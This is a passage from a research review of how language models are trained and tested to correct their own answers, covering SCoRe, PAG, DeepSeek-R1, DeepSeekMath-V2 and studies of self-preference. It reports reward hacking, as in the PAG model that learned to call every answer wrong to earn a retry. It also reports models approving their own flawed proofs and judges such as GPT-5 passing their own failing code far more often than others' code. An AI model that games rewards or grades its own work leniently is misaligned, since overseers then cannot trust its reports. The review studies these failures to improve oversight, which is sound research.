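| Model, and source of the better answers | One answer | Five independent answers | Five attempts in a row |
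|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stronger model | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B, stronger model | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B, itself | 36.8% | 44.4% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, itself | 65.6% | 80.7% | 73.8% |

Successive attempts beat independent ones when the model learned from a stronger teacher, but were clearly worse when it taught itself. Qu and colleagues ran only one round of the self-taught version and expected it to need several more rounds, or full reinforcement learning, to catch up.

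Other researchers reward both the model's answers and its judgments of them. In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) first teach a model by imitation to solve a problem, check the solution, and solve it again if the check finds an error. They then apply reinforcement learning with one of two types of reward. The outcome version gives a reward of 1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. The process version scores every solution this way and also scores every check by whether it was correct.

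Models tend to check a solution by solving the problem again. This gave the most accurate verdicts overall, but it led them to approve too many wrong answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it caught 57% of wrong first answers, while checking without solving again caught 68%. Ma and colleagues chose examples of checking without solving again for the imitation stage, although this method rejected more right answers.

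S²R's best-known result is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% on 500 MATH problems. That gain came from the imitation stage alone, and reinforcement learning with outcome-level rewards then added 2.8 points. The large jump is mostly not evidence of self-correction, because the starting model had no instruction training and the ordinary instruction-trained version scored 83.2%. The better evidence is that reinforcement learning made the model change wrong answers to right ones more often and right answers to wrong ones less often.

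*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) has the model judge individual reasoning steps. The model first learns to prefer correct steps, then learns to flag and replace faulty ones. The researchers separate the phases because a model that is still bad at both detecting and repairing errors gets noisy signals when it learns them together.

### Rewarding the reflection

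In a third group of methods, the model writes a note about its failure before it tries again, as in Reflexion. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) rewarded the note only if the next attempt succeeded, and did not reward the answer itself. They hoped that the model would learn to reflect in general and not just learn the task.

One of the tasks Bensal and colleagues used was Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on its second try from 38.0% to 50.3%. Accuracy on its first try also rose, from 31.7% to 41.6%, though the training never rewarded first tries. They suggest that practice at reflection improves reasoning generally.

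An outside program checks whether the model's first try failed, and the model reflects only if it did, so the method is not intrinsic self-correction, even after training. For Countdown, the program only has to evaluate the model's equation. For the study's other task, calling software functions, the program compares the model's call with the correct one, so its result is an oracle label.

A related method from 2026, Experiential Reinforcement Learning, rewards both the reflection and the successful retry. In the version that *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes, the model then learns to produce the successful retry without the reflection in its prompt, so the correction in effect becomes a better first attempt. The ability to reflect and retry can fade as reinforcement learning continues, so *R³L* (2026) adds some imitation of verified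 corrections to maintain it.

### Knowing when to leave an answer alone

In SCoRe, the model always gives a second answer. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) have the model judge its first answer and revise it only if it judges the answer wrong. They reward each answer for being right and each verdict for being accurate. When they let the reward for the second answer count toward the verdict too, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because that always gave it another chance to earn a reward. They had to train each step only on its own reward, as Kumar and colleagues did.

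They also compared the method with their own version of SCoRe, since Google had not released its code. These are the results for two small models on 500 MATH problems, with the first answer before the arrow and the final one after it:

| Model | No training | Ordinary reinforcement learning, two attempts | SCoRe | PAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.2% → 52.4% | 62.1% → 64.0% | 61.9% → 63.9% | 62.2% → 65.2% |
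| Llama 3 8B | 28.7% → 26.6% | 33.3% → 35.4% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% |

In this replication, SCoRe did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning with two attempts, which was expected to collapse. Under the ordinary method, the model stopped changing most of its answers but still gained about two points from revision. SCoRe's extra stage and bonus may matter less for these models than for Gemini, or the replication may have been less well tuned than the original.

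PAG's advantage in final accuracy is also small, but its verdicts improved much more. After PAG training, Qwen2.5 7B recognized 76% of its wrong answers and 94% of its right ones. After SCoRe training, it recognized only 15% of its wrong answers, about the same as before any training. Some of those low scores probably reflect verdicts that the scoring program couldn't read, because even guessing would give a better combined score on right and wrong answers. Still, a model can learn to produce better second answers without learning to report that the first one was wrong, so an overseer who wants such reports would have to train for them separately.

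Abbasloo and Cheng's method, Self-Disagreement, trains a model to answer a question, argue against its answer in a separate context, and then return to judge the objection and give a final answer. The model must object even when the answer looks correct. The reward depends on the first answer, the verdict on the objection and the final answer, with equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and refusing a right correction. The objection itself is not rewarded, so the model has no incentive to make it weak.

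They also used SCoRe to train the same two open models on the same data. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks before and after each model responded to its own critique.

| Training | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% → 50.0% | 27.0% → 19.9% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% → 53.2% | 32.9% → 31.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% → 55.9% | 36.9% → 37.8% |

SCoRe improved the model's first answers, but the model still lost accuracy when it faced an objection. The test favors Self-Disagreement, which trains a model for this situation, while SCoRe trains a model to recheck its answer without a counterargument. Even so, Self-Disagreement's final answers were less than a point more accurate than its first answers, so its main benefit was to prevent objections from lowering accuracy.

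A test with objections from 17 sources, most of them other models, shows how it did this. When Qwen3 8B was right and the challenger wrong, the untrained model ended with the right answer 53% of the time, the SCoRe version 49% and the Self-Disagreement version 89%. When the model was wrong and the challenger right, the figures were 84%, 86% and 53%. So Self-Disagreement training made the model much less likely to change its answer, even when the challenger was right. The model also became better at telling good objections from bad ones. The odds that it would keep its answer were 9 times as high when the answer was right and the challenger wrong as in the opposite case, compared with 6 times for the untrained model.

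When both the answer and the objection were wrong, the untrained Qwen3 model found the right answer 3.5% of the time, and the Self-Disagreement version 4.3%. Training barely helped in these cases, where the model had to find the correction itself.

### The answer key moves into training

Nearly all these methods depend on known answers, but at different points:

| Method | What earns the reward | Where the reward comes from | Outside help in use |
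|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Better answers after earlier attempts | Known answers, often with a stronger model as teacher | None |
| SCoRe | Both answers, with a bonus for progress | Known answers or program tests | None |
| S²R | The last solution, or every solution and check | Known answers | None |
| PAG | Every answer and every verdict | Known answers | None |
| Reflect, Retry, Reward | The reflection, if the retry succeeds | Known answers or a rule | A signal that the first try failed |
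| Experiential Reinforcement Learning | The reflection and the successful retry | The task environment | None needed for the learned behavior |
| Self-Disagreement | Both answers and the verdict on the objection | Known answers | None, unless someone else objects |

One can object that this is not self-correction at all, because the model learned what to change from an answer key. Kumar and colleagues say that SCoRe uses "entirely self-generated data", but the model generated only the answers, not their grades. These experiments therefore don't test whether a model can improve with no outside information at any point.

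SCoRe uses labels to train a model to correct itself, but the model receives none when it revises a new answer, so its correction is intrinsic at that point. A student who has practiced with an answer key can likewise check an exam paper without one. Requiring the skill to be learned without outside help as well would rule out almost every skill, so it is more useful to distinguish between training and use.

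Labels that can teach a model to revise can also teach it to give better first answers, so a model trained to revise should be compared with one trained on the same labels but not trained to revise. On MATH, this comparison reduces SCoRe's gain to 2.6 points. Labels also limit what the model learns. A program that compares only final answers gives full marks to a right answer with faulty reasoning, so the model earns no extra reward for correcting the reasoning.

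### Transfer to tasks that nobody can check

The need for labels in training would matter much less if self-correction transferred to tasks without an answer key, but most of the evidence so far concerns transfer between tasks that have one. SCoRe's programming result carried over from one set of short Python problems to another. Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on MATH and found that five attempts raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 19.3% to 32.6%. When they trained on GSM8K, which has easier problems, and tested on MATH, the gain was only 0.1 points.

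Ma and colleagues also tested their Qwen model outside mathematics. After mathematical training, its accuracy rose from 61.1% to 90.8% on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and from 37.9% to 61.6% on a logic test. They conclude that self-checking is a general skill. But they measured only final accuracy, and most of the improvement was already present after the imitation stage. The instruction-trained version of the same model, without their method, matched the logic result and scored 81.2% on StrategyQA. Learning to follow instructions could therefore explain much of the gain. A better test would compare how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones on the new tasks.

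Qu and colleagues argue that repeated attempts help with reasoning because the model already has the knowledge it needs. But if the model doesn't know a fact, they expect that training it to correct itself will encourage it to make things up.

Open-ended work such as medical advice or creative writing is hard to reward because no program can mark the answer. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common substitute, a rubric of weighted criteria for each prompt, which another model usually uses to grade the answer. The paper's own method instead shows the rubric to a copy of the model and trains the model to answer as the copy does, without seeing the rubric. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model being trained grades its own answers, though the researchers tested this only on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

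Both methods train models to give better answers, not to correct them on a second attempt, but a rubric score could replace *r*₁ and *r*₂ in SCoRe's reward. A large bonus for progress would then reward any rise in the score from the first attempt to the second. If the grader misses a false claim or gives longer answers higher scores, the model can get the bonus without correcting anything.

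## 2025–2026: reasoning models that check their work as they think

SCoRe taught a model to correct a finished answer on a second try. Reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer, in a chain of thought that can be thousands of words long. They write something like "wait, let me check" and go back over a step. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, and described how it trained the model. R1 became the standard case for studying where this rechecking comes from.

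### Rewarding only the final answer

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in answering questions. They trained it with reinforcement learning alone and called the result R1-Zero. (R1 itself also learned from examples of reasoning.) During training, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded each one for a correct final result and for following the required layout, regardless of how the model reasoned.

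The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

**advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards**

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes all the text of the right answers more likely and all the text of the wrong ones less likely. If answers that include rechecking are right more often, rechecking becomes more common, even though no one asked the model to recheck.

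R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that counts of ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and surged after step 8,000. But the researchers doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped then. Longer answers contain more of most words, so some of the surge may reflect length.

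The paper's best-known example is an "aha moment" from partway through training. While solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, R1-Zero squares both sides twice, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the original equation, where it squares both sides again. The algebra before the restart was correct, and the printed example breaks off before the final answer, so it shows the model rechecking its work but not finding a mistake.

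### Base models already rechecked their work

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025), a group led by Zichen Liu at Sea AI Lab gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to produce R1-Zero. The base model already wrote "wait" and "aha" in some of its answers. In one about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models the group tested also showed some self-reflection.

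Two other studies found similar results. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers gave models misleading reasoning followed by "Wait," and saw them recover at stages of training well before any reinforcement learning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) finds that a small base model also reflects, but much less often than a version trained on R1's outputs.

Reinforcement learning can still make self-checking more common. *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking early in training and clear backtracking later. In *Logic-RL* (2025), words such as "check" and "verify" gradually became more common, and the model was already reflecting by step 10.

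Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the use of the word "wait" through the training of many open models. Eighteen of the models had undergone only reinforcement learning, starting from base models that almost never wrote the word. Their accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of them still wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. Similar phrases, such as "hold on" and "let me check", did not replace it. In OLMo 3, whose developers released every stage of its training, "wait" first became common when the training data began to include reasoning traces, rising from 0.04 to 4 uses per 1,000 tokens. Later reinforcement learning raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13.

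The accuracy gains in those 18 models overstate how much their reasoning improved, since some base models scored badly only because they lacked a suitable prompt. Zichen Liu's group found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0% on five benchmarks with R1's prompt template and 38% with no template. Even so, the results show that a model can gain a lot from reinforcement learning without visibly rechecking its work. Training most likely made R1-Zero recheck its work more often, a habit its base model already had.

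Kou and colleagues also inserted an arithmetic error into some solutions and left others correct, to test whether words like "wait" signal a mistake. After reinforcement learning, OLMo 3's use of these words distinguished flawed solutions from correct ones better than before, but the model also wrote them more often overall. An overseer who treated every "wait" as a sign of a mistake would therefore get many false alarms.

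### Does rechecking change the answer?

Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero reflected more than its base model, but that answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than answers without it. Comparing accuracy this way can mislead, because a model may reflect more on questions it finds hard.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another language model mark every line that stated a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first such line as reflection, then checked whether it changed the answer. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, whether right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one.

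Even a perfect checker could produce the 2% figure. Suppose a model attempts ten problems, gets nine right on its first try, and checks each answer five times. A perfect checker would correct the one wrong answer at the first check and confirm a right answer in each of the other 49, so only 2% of its checks would be corrections. The change in accuracy is more informative. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, with the last two columns calculated from the published figures.

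| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Net share of errors removed | Share of reasoning after first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 30% |
| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 21% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 15% |

Reflection helped every model but made responses considerably longer. It seems to have helped most on easy problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4% on MATH-500, which removed two thirds of its errors, but only from 81.7% to 82.1% on the 2024 AIME. Some of the MATH-500 gain may not be real, because human reviewers rejected about 6% of the answers that the marking model had extracted. If the marking model extracted the wrong answer from a line, a solution can appear to have started with a wrong answer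 when it didn't.

Kang and colleagues also tested the value of reflection more directly, by cutting the reasoning short. When they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, its error rate rose from 2.6% to 5.6%. When a second small model predicted from the question alone whether to allow more reflection, average accuracy fell by 2.9 points and token use by 24.5%.

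Their definition excludes any rechecking before the first complete answer. If a model corrects a sign error in its third line, the correction counts toward a correct first try. The study shows that rechecking a finished answer adds little, but it doesn't measure the checking of individual steps, which may provide much of the benefit.

Training gave similar results. The researchers made six sets of reasoning traces, cut off after the first through sixth candidate answers, and fine-tuned two small models on the same amount of text from each set. Models trained on traces with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Training on more examples of successful correction did not make the models better at correcting themselves. In two other models, reinforcement learning improved first answers by 4.6 and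 7.7 points but increased the contribution of reflection by at most 0.3 points.

Later studies disagree about whether the rechecking in models' written reasoning is real, according to a review by Kou and colleagues. In one study, suppressing words like "wait" reduced accuracy only slightly. In another, models tended to change direction in their text where measurements of their internal states also showed a change of belief, which suggests that at least some of the rechecking is real.

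### DeepSeekMath-V2 and a reward for honest self-assessment

A reward for correct final answers can't train a model to write proofs, because a proof has no final answer to compare and a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) also found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often approved invalid proofs. When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate checker could easily find flaws. The researchers tried to correct this tendency through training.

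They first trained a verifier. Mathematicians graded model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and then predict its grade. Its reward was higher the closer its prediction came to the mathematicians' grade:

**score reward = 1 − |predicted grade − true grade|**

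Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof a 0 gets full marks even if the problems it lists don't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality score the meta-verifier gave the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before.

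They then trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. If the response has the right format, its reward is:

**reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × score reward × quality of the assessment**

The verifier grades the proof, and the score reward now measures how close the model's own grade is to the verifier's. The next table shows the model's reward if its written assessment gets full marks for quality.

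| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model earns a higher reward for admitting failure than for claiming that a bad proof is correct, but a good proof earns much more than either. The model therefore has no reason to fail on purpose, and the best way to earn a high reward is to find and fix problems before finishing.

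"Honest" here means agreeing with the verifier, so the model gets full marks for missing an error if the verifier misses it too. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers had it analyze each proof many times and accepted a reported problem only if most of several follow-up checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic grades replaced human ones. The researchers report that the grades agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

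At test time, a single model wrote, graded and repaired the proofs. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), proof quality rose as the model made more successive attempts, up to eight. When the model used its own grades to choose the best of 32 final proofs, its choices were much better than average, so the grades were informative. However, the trained verifier scored the proofs, so the results can't reveal errors that both the verifier and the proof-writer miss.

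For each contest problem, the model started with 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times, and kept repairing the best for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These scores reflect heavy sampling and better proof-writing as well as self-assessment, so they don't show how much the honesty reward contributed. When the model failed to solve a problem fully, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof, a less prominent finding that matters more for oversight than the scores do.

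### One more revision in 2026

Even if a model has checked its work while thinking, a user can still ask the model to review its finished answer. Zhang's study of 29 open models, some of them reasoning models, is the broadest recent test of this. It covers 82 combinations of model and task, using GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a short passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim).

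| Task | Combinations | Revision lowered accuracy | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 1.7 points | 60.9 points |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 25.5 points | 12.1 points |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 27.6 points | 41.2 points |

Many of the losses are tiny, and on BoolQ, 12 of the 20 were smaller than one point. The biggest losses probably have little to do with reasoning. Devstral 2, a coding model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, well below chance, which suggests unreadable answers or a misunderstood instruction. Zhang also tried five review prompts on BoolQ with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it least.

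The gains on Corr2Cause are doubtful too. Three models from two families had the same initial accuracy, 84.77%, which is probably the score for answering "no" to every question. No model scored more than about half a point above that, before or after revision. The largest gain, from 56.1% to 83.7%, could therefore come merely from the model answering "no" more often after review. The review prompt pushed models toward "no" by telling them to correct any answer that the premises did not justify.

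### The 25-point gain on GSM8K

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, the largest improvement on that task. But 17.4% is far too low for this model. Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0% for its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, before any revision. Other models in Zhang's study also started implausibly low. Qwen2.5-72B started at 40.9%, although Silver and colleagues had measured 95.1% for it on the same benchmark.

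The likely cause is how the models had to answer. Zhang documents the settings for one of the ordinary models, OLMo 3 7B, which had 256 tokens per answer and a raw prompt without the chat format it was trained on. Almost all of its answers were readable, so formatting alone can't explain its 40.4%. A model with so little room may have to skip steps or stop early. If Llama had similar settings, revision mostly gave it a second chance at work it could have finished with a better first prompt. Huang and colleagues had found the same flaw, a weak first prompt, in Self-Refine's word-coverage task three years earlier.

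Llama's changed answers also suggest that the gain would disappear with a normal starting score. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers but made 19% of its right ones wrong. At those rates, a model that began at 71% would lose about 3.4 points. The rates would probably change with a better first prompt, but there is little reason to expect a gain near 25 points.

All five reasoning models distilled from R1 gained 1.6 to 6.5 points on GSM8K after revising their answers. Zhang gives detailed settings for a different reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had 1,024 tokens for its reasoning and ran out on about half of its first attempts. It had another 1,024 tokens for revision, but corrected only 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct ones to wrong. If the distilled models had the same limit, some of their gains may come from the extra tokens.

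### A gate that decides when to revise

Since revision fixes some answers and spoils others, Zhang tried to predict when to use it. The method uses a gate, a small classifier that determines from the first answer whether to request a revision. The gate relies on signals such as the probabilities the model gave to its words, the answer's length, and whether the format is correct, rather than on the model's own opinion of the answer. Training the gate requires collecting examples labeled with the correct answers.

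A gate has to beat two simple policies, keeping every first answer and revising every answer:

**gain over never revising = (repairs allowed − harmful flips allowed) / N**

**gain over always revising = (harmful flips blocked − repairs blocked) / N**

The gate raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 86.0%, allowing 276 repairs and only 106 harmful flips, while always revising lowered it to 72.3%. On Corr2Cause, the gate left Qwen3-Coder's accuracy at the original 56.1%, while revising every answer raised it to the 83.7% mentioned above. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.6 points higher with the gate than with revision alone.

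Zhang also used a selector to choose among the gate and the two simple policies for each combination of model and task. In 10 of the 82 cases, the chosen policy still did worse than keeping the first answers. The successes are provisional, because Zhang could not confirm for every gate that the test questions were separate from those used to tune it.

### Stronger models and easier checks

Stav and colleagues tested fewer models but included a much stronger one, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The table gives accuracy before and after revision. HLE is the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

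| Task | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 78.6% → 92.7% | 60.7% → 82.9% | 97.0% → 100% |
| BBEH, open answers | 35.3% → 47.0% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 80.9% → 82.3% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0% → 42.8% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 84.0% → 85.1% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 13.5% → 20.0% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

(The Gemini Pro score on HLE is from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

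Revision raised every score in the table, unlike most of the results from 2023. The gains were most reliable where checking is mechanical. On satisfiability problems, no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Within BBEH, subtasks that two language models rated easier to verify tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.65.

DeepSeek V3.1 improved on HLE, but it also changed 63% of its correct answers, which looks more like guessing again than checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's net gain on HLE was only about two questions.

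Gemini 3 Pro gained the least, partly because it had few errors to fix. On multiple-choice BBEH, it corrected 25% of its wrong answers and changed 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision stops helping once initial accuracy reaches about 88%, only four points above where Gemini 3 Pro started. Gemini 3 Pro is the strongest model in these studies, and Google has since replaced it, so the studies don't show how an extra revision affects the best models at the end of 2026.

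The wording of the request also matters for reasoning models. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared older revision prompts with their own method, Self-Thought, in which the model writes a general description of the problem, including its variables and constraints, before solving it again. The table gives average accuracy on five tasks after one revision.

| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Self-Thought |
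|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 34% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 55% | 72% |

The older prompts lowered the average score for both reasoning models. Even in Game of 24, where answers are easy to check, Self-Refine cut R1's score from 84.7% to 52.0%, though some of that drop may come from a change in how R1 presented its answers. Self-Thought did better, but its description of the problem depends mainly on the question, so the model could write it before its first attempt. A fair test would include that description when the model gives its first answer.

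### Small models

Small models remain poor at using their own feedback. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic. When a model got a question wrong, it was given its own reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint meant to help without giving the answer away. It then retried the question with the hint. Average accuracy rose by only 4.4%, even though the models retried only the questions they had got wrong and so could not lose any correct answers. Reasoning models gained no more than ordinary ones. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them were repetitive or drifted off the problem.

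Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that if a model fails when shown the correct answer, it would also fail without it. This is plausible but not certain, because writing a useful hint that hides the answer is a different skill from fixing one's own solution, and perhaps a harder one. The 4.4% could also overstate the hints' effect, since some second attempts would have succeeded by chance without a hint.

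## Whether models judge their own work too kindly

A model that approves its own mistake may lack the ability to see it. It may also be able to see the same mistake elsewhere and still let it pass in its own work. Researchers have made three claims about such leniency, and each needs its own test:

- **Self-recognition:** a model can tell text it wrote from text by others.
- **Self-preference:** a model acting as a judge favors its own text beyond what the quality warrants.
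- **Self-attribution bias:** a model rates the same action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

None of these implies the others. A judge can favor text in its own style without knowing who wrote it. It can also judge an action in its own earlier reply too leniently even if it has no general preference for its own text.

The claims about recognition and preference come from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), in which models compared summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from text written by people, and models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

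### Recognizing its own text

Later studies disagreed about whether models have this ability. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, traced much of the disagreement to how researchers test for it. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models recognized their own text better when they had to pick it out of a pair than when they judged a single text. They also did better when the text was in the user's message than when it was presented as the model's own earlier reply.

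Much of the apparent recognition was a judgment of quality, because models tended to pick the better text as their own. A model that does this will score well against weaker writers and badly against stronger ones, even if it can't recognize its own style. St. Amand and colleagues found this pattern, with some models falling below chance against stronger ones. When they instead asked which text was better, the models' answers were closely related to their answers about which text they had written.

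Models still seem to have some ability to recognize their own work after allowing for this. The researchers estimated how each model would do in the easiest format against a writer of equal strength. The estimates were above chance for 21 of 23 models, and clearly above it for 17 of those.

They also trained three small models to identify their own text. In paired comparisons, the models then preferred their own text more often, by a median of 25 percentage points, although they hadn't been trained to judge which text was better. The prompts for identifying text and for choosing the better text were nearly identical, so the models may partly have learned to pick their own text whatever the question. But the training could also increase self-preference on AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark in which a model ranks answers to instructions. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that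 recognizing its own text can lead a model to prefer it.

### Replacing one wrong answer with another

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. Researchers therefore look at cases where the model judging the answers wrote the worse one, so that every vote for its own answer is a mistake. But a model that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, and might have voted for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

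Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a way to separate these explanations. Suppose a judge has answered 100 questions wrongly. It compares each wrong answer with another model's right answer and votes for its own 40 times. The researchers then swap in a third model's wrong answers to the same questions and leave the right answers as they were. If the judge now votes for the wrong answer 35 times, only five of the original 40 votes can be due to authorship:

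**self-preference = vote rate for its own wrong answers − vote rate for another model's wrong answers**

They applied this control to four earlier studies. On open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, other models decided which answer was worse. These are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Self-preference after the control |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
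| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 35.7% | −2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

A negative figure means the judge voted for the other model's worse answer more often than for its own. GPT-4, one of the models the original claim was based on, showed no self-preference on news summaries with the control in place.

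The paper's best-known figure is that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. The abstract uses the same number for a different quantity, the results that stayed statistically significant. In the paper's main table, 89.6% is the plain average of the percentage reductions in 50 of the 54 combinations of judge and task. Including the other four, which involve news summaries, raises the average to 93.5%.

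Even the correct version of the figure is easy to misread. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge favored the other model's wrong answer, and these offset smaller reductions elsewhere. The "measured self-preference" is also only the raw share of votes for the judge's own worse answer, so a judge that chose between the two answers at random would score 50%, and the control would remove all of it.

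The judges in those 50 combinations voted for their own worse answer 38.8% of the time on average, and 4.8 percentage points of this remained after the control. But 28 of the 54 combinations still showed significant self-preference, averaging about 10 points. The control therefore removes most of the effect that earlier studies reported, but some judges, more often the larger ones, still show real self-preference.

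One objection is that two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways. If a judge repeats the mistake it made when solving the problem, its own wrong answer will look right, while a different wrong answer may look wrong. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Three of the eleven judges still favored their own version by 8 to 13 points, and the other eight did not favor theirs.

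### Grading against objective criteria

Developers increasingly have models grade answers against rubrics, with a yes or a no for each criterion. This leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether rubrics also prevent self-preference. For programming problems, each criterion was a test that a computer had already run, and the judge had to say whether the program passed it. The table shows how often judges said a program had passed a test it had failed.

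| Judge | Its own programs | Programs by unrelated models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge in the study, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it also had by far the highest ratio. The high ratio doesn't show in its overall accuracy because its own failed tests are a tiny part of the total.

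GPT-5 also fails fewer tests than the other models, so its errors may be subtler and harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. These figures are imprecise because each comparison had fewer than 250 tests, but they are far above 1.

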